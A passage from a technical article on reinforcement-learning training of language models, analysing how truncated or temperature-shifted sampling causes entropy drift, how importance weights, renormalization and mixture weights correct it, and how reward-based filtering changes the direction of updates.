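How a system treats responses that hit the length limit can change the sign of N. For example, a group might have two correct responses of 1,000 tokens and two that the system cut off at 2,000. If the system counts the unfinished responses as failures, the correct ones have an advantage of +0.5 and the unfinished ones −0.5, so N = (1,000 − 2,000)/6,000 = −0.17. Other systems give unfinished responses zero reward when computing the baseline but exclude them from the loss (masking). This leaves only the two correct responses, still with advantages of +0.5, so N = +0.5. If the system excluded the unfinished responses before computing the baseline, both remaining advantages would be zero and the group would produce no update.

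Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems in groups of eight. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and about 30% reached the limit. The main sampler kept the 20 most probable tokens and then applied top-p 0.95. Before each update, they measured entropy on a fixed set of responses to 64 held-out prompts. The table gives the average change in entropy per step over 10 to 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Entropy started at about 300 of these units.

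| Sampler | Exclude unfinished responses | Count as failures, N set to zero | Count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

In the first row, N was about +0.30 for exclusion and −0.08 for counting failures, and entropy moved as the sign law predicts. At temperature 1.2, the only flatter sampler, every sign reversed. With exact sampling, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Even mild truncation, with top-p 0.99 alone, produced a difference of 5.9 units per step between exclusion and counting failures, compared with 21.3 for the main sampler.

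Another experiment varied only the net advantage, N, by adding the same constant to every advantage in a group. The change in entropy was linear in N under truncation, but the slope was indistinguishable from zero under exact sampling. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the rewards and the sampler stayed the same.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from a different family, the effects had the same signs and the amount of drift was similar, but the entropy response was only about an eighth as large. The size also depends on the loss function. Giving each response, rather than each token, equal weight makes N zero when unfinished responses count as failures. In the 2B runs, this weighting reduced the rise in entropy to about 2 units per step.

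### Why setting the net advantage to zero is not enough

In the truncated runs, entropy still rose by 2.4 units per step when N was zero. This remaining drift comes from a covariance between advantages and sharpness gaps. Failed responses tend to pass through prefixes where the learner is less certain, and truncation removes more probability there. In a nine-billion-parameter model, the average gap was 0.0055 on complete but incorrect responses and 0.0040 on correct ones. Negative advantages therefore coincided with larger gaps, which raised entropy regardless of the baseline. When unfinished responses counted as failures, the net advantage accounted for 66–78% of the entropy drift in batches from this model, and the covariance accounted for the rest.

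The covariance starts small but can grow. Wang and colleagues solve a simplified case in which the sampler keeps k equally likely tokens and drops a large number of equally unlikely ones. If x is the total probability of the dropped tokens, a constant advantage c changes it at the rate

dx/dt = −ηcκ x²(1 − x)

where κ depends only on the number of tokens in each set. With a negative advantage, x grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger, until it passes two thirds. By their formula, x reaches one half after a finite time, and starting from 6% instead of 3% halves that time. With a positive advantage, x shrinks ever more slowly, roughly as 1/t. A push away from a truncated sampler can therefore outrun an equally strong pull toward it. Top-p limits the push because it never drops more than 1 − p of the probability, whereas top-k has no such limit.

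Runs of up to 100 steps with the 2B model followed this pattern. Accuracy on held-out problems started at 44–47%. The table shows averages over two or three runs.

| Sampler and rule | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy at step 50 | Accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, count as failures | 4.4–5.5 | 0% | stopped at step 50 |
| Truncated, failures, N set to zero | 4.5–6.5 | 23% | 22% |
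| Truncated, exclude unfinished responses | 0.07 | 65% | 65% |
| Truncated, failures, gap-weighted baseline | 0.20–0.29 | 67% | 69% |
| Exact, failures, N set to zero | 0.22–0.26 | 66% | 70% |

Setting N to zero delayed the entropy explosion by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it. Excluding the unfinished responses drove entropy close to zero, but accuracy stayed within about five points of the best runs. At least over 100 steps, pushing the policy away from the sampler did far more damage than pulling it toward the sampler.

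The gap-weighted baseline weights each reward by the response's length times its average gap. This weighting makes the two parts of the entropy drift cancel in every group at every step. In these runs, the baseline worked as well as exact sampling.

Wang and colleagues tested whether high entropy would keep growing on its own, without a mismatch between the sampler and the model. They raised the starting entropy from 0.30 to 0.40 by shrinking the model's logits, then trained with N set to zero. Under truncation, entropy passed 1.0 by step 28, compared with 43 to 46 steps from the normal start. With exact sampling, entropy fell back to 0.30, so the runaway growth required the mismatch.

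### Weights can repair temperature but not truncation

Changing the temperature leaves every token with nonzero probability, so exact importance weights exist and remove the drift. A simpler option is to divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature before computing probabilities. The learner's distribution then equals the sampler's, and the training target becomes expected reward at that temperature.

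Top-k and top-p sampling never draw some tokens, so there are no samples of those tokens to weight. For each token that remains, p/q equals the total probability p(S) of the kept set S, so all of them get the same weight. When C is removed in the three-answer example, A and B both have a weight of 0.9. If every answer earns a reward of 1 and the system uses no baseline, the correct update is zero, but the truncated sampler gives +0.067 for A, +0.033 for B and −0.1 for C. Weighting changes these to +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, which reduces the drift by a tenth and leaves its direction unchanged.

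No other set of weights works either. Each draw of A or B lowers C's logit in proportion to that draw's weight, and because C is never drawn, nothing raises it again. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a constant advantage, the expected update to the logits is zero only if every weight is zero.

Their experiments agree with the algebra. The tokens kept in the shortened list had an average total probability of 0.99. With exact token weights, 98% of the difference between excluding unfinished responses and scoring them as failures remained. Making four clipped updates per batch instead of one increased the difference sevenfold.

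Standard monitoring can miss the problem. By default, vLLM returns token probabilities from before truncation. If the sampler and trainer have identical parameters and there is no engine mismatch, a system that uses these probabilities computes a weight of 1 for every token. The two distributions then appear to match, even though the tokens were drawn from the truncated one.

An average loss of 1% per token also compounds over a long response. If the kept set had a probability of 0.99 at each of a thousand tokens, a learner sampling without truncation would use only tokens from the list in about one of every 23,000 responses.

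Truncation also undermines the theory behind methods like PPO. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on how much an update improves expected reward. The bound requires the sampler to give positive probability to everything the learner might produce. Top-k and top-p can violate this condition, so Yang and colleagues trained at temperature 1 with both switched off.

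### Renormalizing the learner over the sampled tokens

The alternative is to apply the truncation to the learner as well. For each prefix, the training software sets the probabilities of the dropped tokens to zero and rescales the others to sum to one:

log p_S(y) = log p(y) − log p(S)

This makes the learner's distribution equal to the sampler's, so the average score is zero at every prefix and the drift disappears. It gives the same result as score centering, which subtracts the average score directly. With the 2B model, the entropy changes under truncation shrank to between −0.7 and +0.1 units per step for all three rules, and accuracy after 100 steps was 69%.

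Renormalization also changes the target to the expected reward of a model that answers under the same truncation. In the three-answer example, that model can only answer A or B, so C gets no credit for being correct. A bad token outside the list gets no penalty either, and it can reappear if the developer later deploys the model without truncation. Renormalization is therefore the right correction for a model that will run with the same top-k or top-p settings, but it does not recover what the learner would have gained from exact sampling.

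The idea predates current reasoning models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced an algorithm that restricts the model to a list of top-p tokens and rescales their probabilities. The algorithm takes this list from a copy of the model that it refreshes only at intervals. For its open model DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek instead recorded the tokens available at each step of generation and applied the same restriction when computing the learner's probabilities. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical blog post, gives the method's name as "Keep Sampling Mask". Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft, Xiaomi and Cognition have since adopted it.

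Recomputing the list from the learner's probabilities saves storage, but engine mismatch can change the list. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the sampled token fell outside the recomputed list about 0.06% of the time, and they added it back.

#### Effects on accuracy

The largest accuracy comparison used MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, a reasoning model with nine billion parameters. Wang and colleagues started from a version already trained for 20 steps under uncorrected truncation, then trained it for ten more steps under each of several rules, with four runs per rule. Unfinished responses counted as failures, and long complete ones received a penalty.

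Accuracy on 300 held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3% with the uncorrected rule, but rose to 83.5% with N set to zero and to 84.2% with a renormalized learner. With exact sampling, the uncorrected rule reached 84.0%, and setting N to zero made almost no difference.

The same change to the advantages helped only with the truncated sampler, which supports the explanation. The size of the gains is less certain, because the 95% interval for renormalization runs from 2.6 to 15.1 points and part of the improvement may be recovery from damage in the first 20 steps. All evaluations also used the truncated sampler, which matches the renormalized learner's target. The good result from setting N to zero may not last, because the 2B model collapsed in a longer run.

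Developers of TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, saw the same pattern in entropy when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, as Wang and colleagues report. With top-k 512 and top-p 0.95, entropy ended at 3.63, even though that run used importance weights. It ended at 0.69 with top-p switched off, and at 0.54 when they kept the truncation but renormalized the learner's probabilities over the remaining tokens. They ran each setting only once.

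### How common is the mismatch?

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. They left 18 of these out of their count because they had collected them specifically from software that truncates by default. The other 105 were divided as follows:

| Training sampler | Number |
|---|---|
| No truncation, and the learner applies the sampling temperature | 46 |
| Truncation with a correction | 2 |
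| Truncation without a correction | 5 |
| Temperature that the learner does not apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Seven of the 55 recipes that disclose a sampler, or 13%, therefore have an uncorrected mismatch. This share can't be extended to commercial training, because most reports on large models do not disclose the sampler. The top-p and top-k values that developers publish with a model are usually for evaluation, so readers can't infer the training settings from them.

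Software defaults can also cause a mismatch. Of the 19 training programs in the survey, 13 divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature, 5 do not, and 1 was unclear. ROLL samples by default at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and corrects for neither the temperature nor the truncation. In Megatron-LM, a developer who never sets top-k may still get truncation, because the generation server appears to fill in the model's recommended value, which is 20 for Qwen3. Several projects added safeguards during 2026, including torchtitan, which now rejects any top-p below 1.

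### Does a higher temperature stabilize training?

Some developers recommend sampling above temperature 1. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA and compared temperatures early and late in training. Early on, a temperature of 0.6 led to falling rewards and lower accuracy on a mathematics competition. A temperature of 1.2 gave lower rewards at first but steadier progress, and eventually overtook 0.6. The higher temperature also did better late in training, although it only delayed the decline in entropy. They attribute the benefit to more varied responses, which keep the model from settling too early on poor patterns.

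Whether drift contributed depends on whether the learner applied the sampling temperature, which *Scaling Up RL* does not report. If the learner did, temperature caused no drift, and the variety of the responses is the more likely explanation. If it did not, a temperature of 0.6 would have raised entropy whenever the net advantage was negative, as temperature 0.7 did in the 2B experiments. Repeating the comparison with and without the temperature in the learner would separate the two explanations.

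In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its own correct and sufficiently short responses. Training was stable when responses were sampled at temperature 1.0. At 0.3 and 0.6, responses became too short and accuracy fell, in some cases to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising and training did not converge. They attribute the failures to the mismatch between the sampling temperature and the learner's temperature of 1.

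The sign law suggests why sampling temperatures above and below 1 both failed. Every response in this method has a positive weight, so the drift always pulls the learner toward the sampler, sharpening it at temperatures below 1 and flattening it at temperatures above 1. The reported lengths and losses fit this account, though Zhao and colleagues did not measure entropy in these comparisons. Their stable recipe still had a mismatch, because it combined temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95. With only positive weights, that truncation also pulls the learner toward the sampler, but in the simplified model the pull weakens as training proceeds.

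## How should samples from several temperatures or models be weighted in one batch?

Some training systems draw responses to one prompt from several samplers, such as the same model at two temperatures, or the learner and a stronger model. Developers do this for variety, since a solution the learner rarely writes at one setting may turn up at another. They must then choose how to weight each response, because any of the samplers could have produced it.

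Suppose that half the responses in the three-answer example come from the learner at temperature 1 and half from temperature 0.5. One option is to weight each response by its own sampler. Responses from the temperature-1 half then have a weight of 1, and the others have a weight of p/q, so answer C counts for either 1 or 4.6 depending on where it came from. The other option ignores the origin and divides by the answer's probability in the batch as a whole:

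w(y) = p(y) / ( ½ p(y) + ½ q(y) )

This rule is the balance heuristic from *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995). They used it in computer graphics to estimate the brightness of a pixel from light paths sampled by several methods, and called the general approach multiple importance sampling.

| Answer | Learner p | Temperature 0.5, q | Mixture | Own-sampler weight | Mixture weight |
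|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 1 or 0.77 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.196 | 0.248 | 1 or 1.53 | 1.21 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 1 or 4.6 | 1.64 |

Both options are unbiased, but their variances differ. The next table gives the variance of the estimated update with a baseline of 0.4, relative to a batch of the same size drawn entirely from the learner. The last column is for a system that discards the temperature-0.5 half.

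| Logit | Own-sampler weights | Balance heuristic | Discard the temperature-0.5 half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| All three together | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Own-sampler weights do worse overall than discarding half the batch, because the occasional C with a weight of 4.6 adds more noise than the extra responses remove. With the balance heuristic, the extra responses are worth keeping, although drawing every response from the learner would still be better. The logit of A is an exception, but dividing by the sum of the weights reduces its figure from 2.4 to about 1.1 in large batches.

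The balance heuristic never has the higher variance of the two. Each answer adds p²g² divided by the mixture probability to its average squared contribution, whereas the other method divides p²g² by each sampler's probability separately and averages the two results. The mixture probability is the average of the samplers' probabilities, and dividing by the average of two positive numbers never gives more than dividing by each and averaging the results.

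### Why no mixture weight exceeds 2

The learner supplies half the batch, so an answer's mixture probability is at least half its learner probability, and its weight is at most 2. If the learner supplies a share a, every weight is at most 1/a, however badly the other samplers match the learner. Owen and Zhou (2000) call such samplers defensive mixtures in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*.

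A defensive mixture can also correct for truncation, which weighting alone can't do if every response came from a shortened token list. If the second half of the batch can contain only A and B, C can still appear in the learner's half. C has a mixture probability of 0.05 and a weight of 2, while A and B each have a weight of 0.95. With these weights, the expected update is exactly right.

The drawback is that the system needs every sampler's probability for every response. For two temperatures of the same model, this takes little extra compute, because one set of logits gives both probabilities. For a second model, the system also has to run each response through that model. If the text came from a website or a closed product, its probabilities may be unavailable.

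### Samplers as strata

A stratified survey divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. Samplers are like strata, except that they overlap, since either temperature can produce any answer. A telephone survey that calls from a landline list and a mobile list has the same difficulty. Someone on both lists has two chances of selection, and the statistician can add up the chances and weight by the total. The balance heuristic does this for responses. If a batch of n responses contains n₁ from the learner and n₂ from the other sampler, the weight is

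w(y) = n p(y) / ( n₁ p(y) + n₂ q(y) )

and the denominator is the number of times y should appear in the batch.

Fixing n₁ and n₂ in advance is better than choosing a sampler at random for each response, because it removes the variance caused by the changing mix. In the example, this lowers the variance by less than 2%. Fixing the counts matters more for small groups, where random choice could produce a group with no responses from the learner, which would remove the ceiling on the weights.

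The formula also assumes that n₁ and n₂ do not depend on the rewards. A system that calls a second sampler only after the learner has failed breaks this assumption.

### Long responses

Suppose each response consists of ten independent choices instead of one, each with the same probabilities of A, B and C as before. The system picks one temperature for all ten, so the opening of a response is evidence about its temperature. Only 8% of responses that open with nine A's come from the temperature-1 half, compared with 82% of those that open with a C.

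The probability of the next token in the pooled batch is therefore

a · p(next | prefix) + (1 − a) · q(next | prefix),
where a = p(prefix) / ( p(prefix) + q(prefix) )

and a is one half only at the start. After nine A's, the next choice is C in 2.8% of responses, so the correct weight for that C is 3.5. A plain average of the two samplers' token probabilities gives 1.64, less than half of what is needed. The limit of 2 applies to the whole response, while a single token's weight can rise to 1/a.

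Multiplying the plain averages across the response does not help. The resulting weight should average 1, but it averages 1.1 for ten choices and about 55 for a hundred.

It seems better to weight each token by p/q for the sampler that drew it. This removes the drift at every prefix but, like all token weights, doesn't correct the mix of prefixes.

A mixture weight for the whole response remains exact at any length, but it stops being useful on long responses. With a hundred choices, a typical response from the learner has a weight close to 2, and a typical response from temperature 0.5 has a weight of about 0.0002. The balance heuristic then effectively discards the temperature-0.5 half of the batch. This is safe, but it wastes nearly all the compute used to generate that half.

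### What a pooled baseline does

Group-relative methods usually subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, regardless of which temperature or model produced the response. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out the effect for two temperatures in *TGRL*. Let Δ be the mean reward of the high-temperature responses minus that of the low-temperature ones. Compared with using each temperature's own mean, using the pooled mean raises every high-temperature advantage by Δ times the low-temperature share of the group, and lowers every low-temperature advantage by Δ times the high-temperature share.

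In the three-answer example, the expected reward is 0.4 at temperature 1 and 0.217 at temperature 0.5, so the pooled mean is 0.309 on average. Compared with subtracting each temperature's own mean, subtracting the pooled mean raises the advantage of the learner's responses, sampled at temperature 1, by an average of 0.091 and lowers the advantage of the others by the same amount, whether or not the responses are correct.

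The shift is harmless on average for responses with exact weights, including the learner's own, because their average score is zero. For unweighted responses from temperature 0.5, it causes drift, because their advantages now average −0.091, which pushes the learner away from the sharper sampler. In this example, the drift happens to bring the expected update to C's logit closer to its true value of 0.06. The update is 0.042 with the pooled mean and 0.038 with separate means.

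If A were the only correct answer, the shift would do the opposite. Samples at temperature 0.5 would score 0.783 on average, compared with 0.6 for the learner's own. Their advantages would be positive on average, and the learner would drift toward the sharper sampler, which lowers entropy by the sign law for a single temperature. So the direction of the error can change from prompt to prompt, depending on which temperature scores better.

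Subtracting a separate mean reward for each sampler removes the shift but requires at least two responses per sampler, since a lone response's reward minus its own mean is always zero. Another option is to use the weighted mean reward as the baseline. With balance weights, this estimates the learner's expected reward, 0.4.

### Published methods with several temperatures

Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, sample each prompt at several temperatures and pool the rewards, because the best temperature takes a lot of compute to find and can change during training. Their published loss divides the current model's probability by the old model's, and neither probability accounts for the sampling temperature. The first update on a batch therefore treats every response as if it were sampled at temperature 1,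 which makes the update a biased estimate of the gradient of expected reward at that temperature.

The method nevertheless worked about as well as a carefully chosen single temperature. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, a mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 performed about as well as the fastest single setting and overtook it at step 95. Zhuang and colleagues then combined temperature 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1, which were too high to train on alone, and matched the best single temperature. With four temperatures between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy was 0.51 instead of 0.56.

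The pooled baseline may partly explain this robustness. Suppose a group has equal numbers of responses from temperature 1, where 40% succeed, and from four very hot temperatures, where all fail. The mean reward is 0.08, so each hot response has an advantage of only −0.08, and all the information about which answers are right still comes from the temperature-1 responses. By the sign law, the push away from the hot samplers should also sharpen the learner, which would partly offset the noise.

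A related experiment varied the sampling temperature from token to token, raising it where the model was uncertain. It compared an update that applied each token's sampling temperature to the learner with one that used a fixed temperature. The matched version was more accurate and more stable, especially early in training. This is the work's only direct test of the temperature mismatch, and the result favors correcting it.

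#### A low-temperature response as a reference

TGRL (temperature-grouped reinforcement learning) draws four responses per prompt, one at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. All four count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, but only the three hot responses produce an update. This avoids the drift that an unweighted update from the cold response would cause. Lin and colleagues interpret the reward gap Δ as the gain from exploration on that prompt, and the pooled mean includes this gain in the update from the hot responses.

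Both probabilities in TGRL's ratio use temperature 1.2, so the natural target is the expected reward of the model at 1.2. The cold response is independent of the hot ones, so its reward is a valid baseline in Williams's sense, like the other rewards in leave-one-out. With mean subtraction alone, the expected update is three quarters of the gradient at temperature 1.2, whatever reward the cold response gets.

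Other parts of TGRL do change the update. It divides by the standard deviation and by response length, and it gives more weight to tokens whose distribution differs most between the two temperatures. The cold response also produces updates from groups that would otherwise have none. If all three hot responses are right and the cold one is wrong, each hot response has an advantage of 0.58, or −0.58 in the reverse case.

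The experiments separate the grouping from the token weights. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | 14-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at temperature 0.3 | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO at temperature 1.2 | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Mixed groups, equal token weights | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Mixed groups, TGRL token weights | 69.4% | 70.2% |

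Mixed groups alone added 1.2 and 1.6 points over GRPO at temperature 1.2, even though they update on three responses instead of four. The reward gap averages out of the update, so the gain more likely comes from the standard deviation or ordinary variation between runs than from a reward for exploration. Replacing the cold response's reward with that of a fourth hot response, also excluded from the update, would help identify the cause.

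#### One temperature at a time

TAMPO, the method in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), chooses one temperature for each training step from ten candidates between 0.6 and 1.5. No group therefore has two samplers, and a pooled baseline causes no error. TAMPO applies the chosen temperature to both the learner and the sampler in the ratio, so each step follows the gradient of expected reward at that temperature, apart from GRPO's usual scaling and clipping. The target over the whole run is an average of these expected rewards, weighted by how often the method chooses each temperature.

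TAMPO chooses the temperature by calculating how likely each response would have been at every candidate temperature. It credits the temperatures that make successful responses likely and penalizes those that make failures likely. This calculation has its own sampling problem, because the responses were all sampled at the temperature in use and the method does not weight them to correct for this.

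In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TAMPO answered 44.5% of problems correctly on average across five mathematics benchmarks. The best of three fixed temperatures reached 42.6%, and raising the temperature steadily from 0.9 to 1.5 reached 42.8%. TAMPO's advantage depends on its settings, since scores fell to between 40.9% and 43.6% when Dang and colleagues tried five other combinations of its smoothing rate and its rule for picking temperatures. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes its score by more than three points.

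### Responses from outside the learner

Temperature mixtures at least have known probabilities. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, add written solutions from an outside source whose probabilities are unknown. For each token of an outside solution, their weight is

2p / ( q_out + p_old )

where q_out is an estimate of the outside source's probability and p_old is the probability under the copy of the learner that generated the rest of the batch. This looks like the balance heuristic with equal shares, but RL-PLUS applies it only to the outside solutions. The learner's own responses keep their ordinary ratio.

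The update would therefore be biased even if q_out were exact. If each solution is treated as one choice, the two sources have equal shares, and p_old equals p, then a solution's total influence is p × (½ + q_out/(p + q_out)) instead of p. It ranges from half the correct amount, for solutions that the outside source never gives, to nearly one and a half times that amount, for solutions it strongly favors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a bias and show that it is bounded, whereas dividing by p_old alone could produce a bias of any size.

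The estimate of q_out is the average of p_old and a uniform distribution, whose value is set to 1 for convenience. Applied to single tokens, this gives a first-update weight of 4p/(3p + 1), where p is the learner's probability for the token. The weight is 1 when p is 1, 0.31 when p is 0.1, and 0.04 when p is 0.01. It therefore suppresses the unfamiliar tokens that the learner should pick up from the outside solutions. A second factor, a power of 1 − p, has the opposite effect, reducing the credit for tokens the learner already finds likely.

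The choice of denominator made a large difference on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Plain GRPO without outside data averaged 45.5% on six benchmarks. Adding outside solutions lowered the average to 41.7% when dividing by p_old, but raised it to 47.5% when dividing by the estimate of q_out. The full method reached 53.4%, or 50.9% without the second factor. The ablation labeled as removing multiple importance sampling has exactly the same scores as plain GRPO, so it appears to remove the outside data as well and provides little evidence about the weight's effect.

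#### Hints after a failure

*REX-RAG* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions with a search engine, and generates the extra responses with the learner itself. When a response fails, the system may keep its text up to the point of failure, insert a short hint from a fixed list, and let the learner continue. It then keeps the hinted responses to which the learner assigns the highest probability, up to a ratio α of 0.12 hinted responses to ordinary ones.

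The weight for every token in the batch is the balance heuristic with token probabilities:

(1 + α) p / ( p + α q_hint )

For the inserted words, q_hint is their frequency in the list of hints. If the learner gives such a word a probability of 0.001 and the list makes it certain, its weight is about 0.009, so the learner hardly trains on the hint. Jiang and colleagues point out that without the correction, the update would give inserted words too much weight. Failed responses would drive those words' probabilities toward zero, and successful ones would make the learner repeat them.

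After the hint, the learner samples from its own distribution, so q_hint equals p and each token's weight is exactly 1. But the learner would almost never have reached that prefix on its own, so a weight for the whole response would be close to zero. The token weights instead train the learner at full strength to continue from a hint that it will not receive in deployment. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the learner's expected reward without hints, although what the learner picks up from it may still transfer.

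The weight formula also leaves out the filter that selects the more probable hinted responses, and it uses a fixed α even though the system generates fewer hinted responses when the learner succeeds more often.

In a three-billion-parameter model, removing parts of the method changed average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Version | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
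| With importance weights | 38.7% | 28.2% |
| Without importance weights | 33.4% | 29.1% |

The weights raised the score by 5.3 points with the filter on and lowered it by 0.9 with the filter off. This is consistent with token weights being unable to correct for prefixes that the learner rarely reaches, since the filter removes the most extreme of these. Comparing REX-RAG with the earlier Search-R1, whose better version scored 33.6%, is less informative because REX-RAG also raised the limit on search turns from two to five.

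## When does discarding responses change the direction of learning?

Discarding responses because of their rewards can bias the update, since the reward is part of what each response contributes. Some reward filters only lengthen the expected update without changing its direction, while others shift it from one prompt to another or from one answer to another.

### Groups with equal rewards

The DAPO training recipe (Yu et al., 2025) includes a step called dynamic sampling. As *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) describes it, the system draws a batch of prompts, generates a fixed-size group of responses for each, and discards every group whose rewards are all equal. It then draws more prompts until the batch is full.

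The advantages in a discarded group are all zero, so the group's update U is zero. If K is the chance that a group has mixed rewards, then

E[U] = K · E[U | mixed], so E[U | mixed] = E[U] / K

The selection formula gives the same result. The covariance between selection and U is (1 − K)·E[U], a multiple of the unfiltered update, so the bias makes that update longer without changing its direction. With many prompts, K is the average keep rate, and it rescales every prompt's contribution by the same factor.

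For rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt with success rate J and groups of G responses has a keep rate of 1 − J^G − (1 − J)^G. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Keep rate | Groups generated per group kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12.9 |

Xiong and colleagues object that dynamic sampling biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, because the hardest and easiest prompts rarely survive. The batch does contain fewer of these prompts, but their surviving groups have larger updates on average. Suppose two prompts have success rates of 50% and 5%, each controlled by a single logit. The average group update is 0.219 for the first prompt and 0.042 for the second. Among surviving groups, the averages are 0.220 and 0.123. The second prompt supplies only a quarter of the surviving groups, so the ratio of the prompts' total contributions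 is 5.3 to 1, the same as without the filter. Hard prompts get small updates because of the expected-reward objective, not because of the filter.

DAPO's filter makes updates less noisy, because every group in the batch contributes a gradient, and it increases the effective step size by a factor that changes during training. In Xiong and colleagues' runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of four, DAPO averaged 45.9% on four mathematics benchmarks and plain GRPO averaged 45.3%. Such a small gain is plausible if the filter doesn't change the direction of learning.

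### Where the zero-update argument fails

The argument holds only if the whole loss vanishes on a discarded group. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, which keeps the learner from moving too far from its starting point. Sang and colleagues write this penalty into the loss for every token, so it has a gradient even when all advantages are zero. Discarding the group also discards the penalty, so the penalty on a prompt, relative to the reward term, falls to roughly K times its intended strength, or 8% for a prompt with a success rate of 1%. The learner is therefore least constrained to stay near the reference model on prompts that it nearly always fails or nearly always solves. An entropy bonus has the same problem. Sang and colleagues avoid the issue by training without the KL penalty, in line with some recent recipes.

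The argument also doesn't cover filters that predict difficulty beforehand, because they discard groups that might have had mixed rewards. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from the starting model, then removed prompts with no correct responses or more than 37.5% correct. By the binomial formula, this removes 44% of prompts with a true success rate of 5%, and 77% of those with a rate of 50%. Unlike in dynamic sampling, the removal is permanent, so a prompt that was too hard at the start never returns when the learner improves. The update on each remaining prompt is unbiased, but the target becomes expected reward on a different mix of prompts. Other systems predict during generation. Gholipour and colleagues describe Selective Rollout, which stops a whole group once its responses are similar enough.

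Thresholds above zero cause a different error. Su, Wan and colleagues (*Failure makes the agent stronger*, 2025) train models to repair failed calls to software tools, using rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. They keep a group only if its reward variance exceeds one threshold, and keep a response within it only if the size of its advantage exceeds another. The first threshold can discard groups with low but nonzero variance, even though dividing by the standard deviation would make their updates as large as any other group's.

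The threshold on single responses can remove all the failures from a group. With one success among eight responses, GRPO's advantages are 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep only the success.

### Filters on success

The mean scores of successes and failures determine what a reward filter does to a single prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policy gradient is ∇J = E[R s]. Dividing by the success rate gives the mean score of a success, and the mean score of a failure follows because scores average to zero over all responses:

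E[s | success] = ∇J / J
E[s | failure] = −∇J / (1 − J)

Both are multiples of the true gradient. With exact sampling, a filter that depends only on a 0-or-1 reward can therefore only rescale the expected update for a single prompt, or reverse it if failures end up with positive weight. But a model learns from many prompts with the same parameters, so changing the prompts' relative weights changes the direction of the overall update.

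The effect of keeping only successes depends on the baseline and on how the system averages. If every success has a weight of 1, there is no baseline, and the system pools successes from all prompts, the discarded failures would have contributed nothing, so the direction is unchanged, as with dynamic sampling. If the system instead averages the successes for each prompt separately, each prompt's update is ∇J/J, the gradient of log J, and hard prompts gain weight.

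If the system calculates advantages from the full group and then drops the failures, it loses a share J of the expected update, where J is the prompt's success rate. When J is 90%, nine tenths of the expected update comes from penalizing the rare failures. If the system instead recomputes the baseline on the successes alone, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The table gives the weight of a prompt's gradient under several rules, relative to the weight for a prompt with a 50% success rate. These values apply to groups large enough to contain many successes and many failures.

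| Rule | Objective for one prompt | Weight at 5% success | Weight at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, nothing discarded | J | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √J | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Successes only, averaged per prompt, no baseline | log J | 10 | 0.5 |
| Successes only, advantages from the full group | J − J²/2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Equal numbers of successes and failures, new mean | log(J/(1 − J)) | 5.3 | 5.3 |

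Training on successes without a baseline also adds noise on prompts where there is nothing to learn. If a prompt has two correct answers and no wrong ones, a group-mean baseline gives an update of exactly zero. Without the baseline, each batch reinforces whichever answer happened to come up more often.

### Keeping the widest spread of rewards

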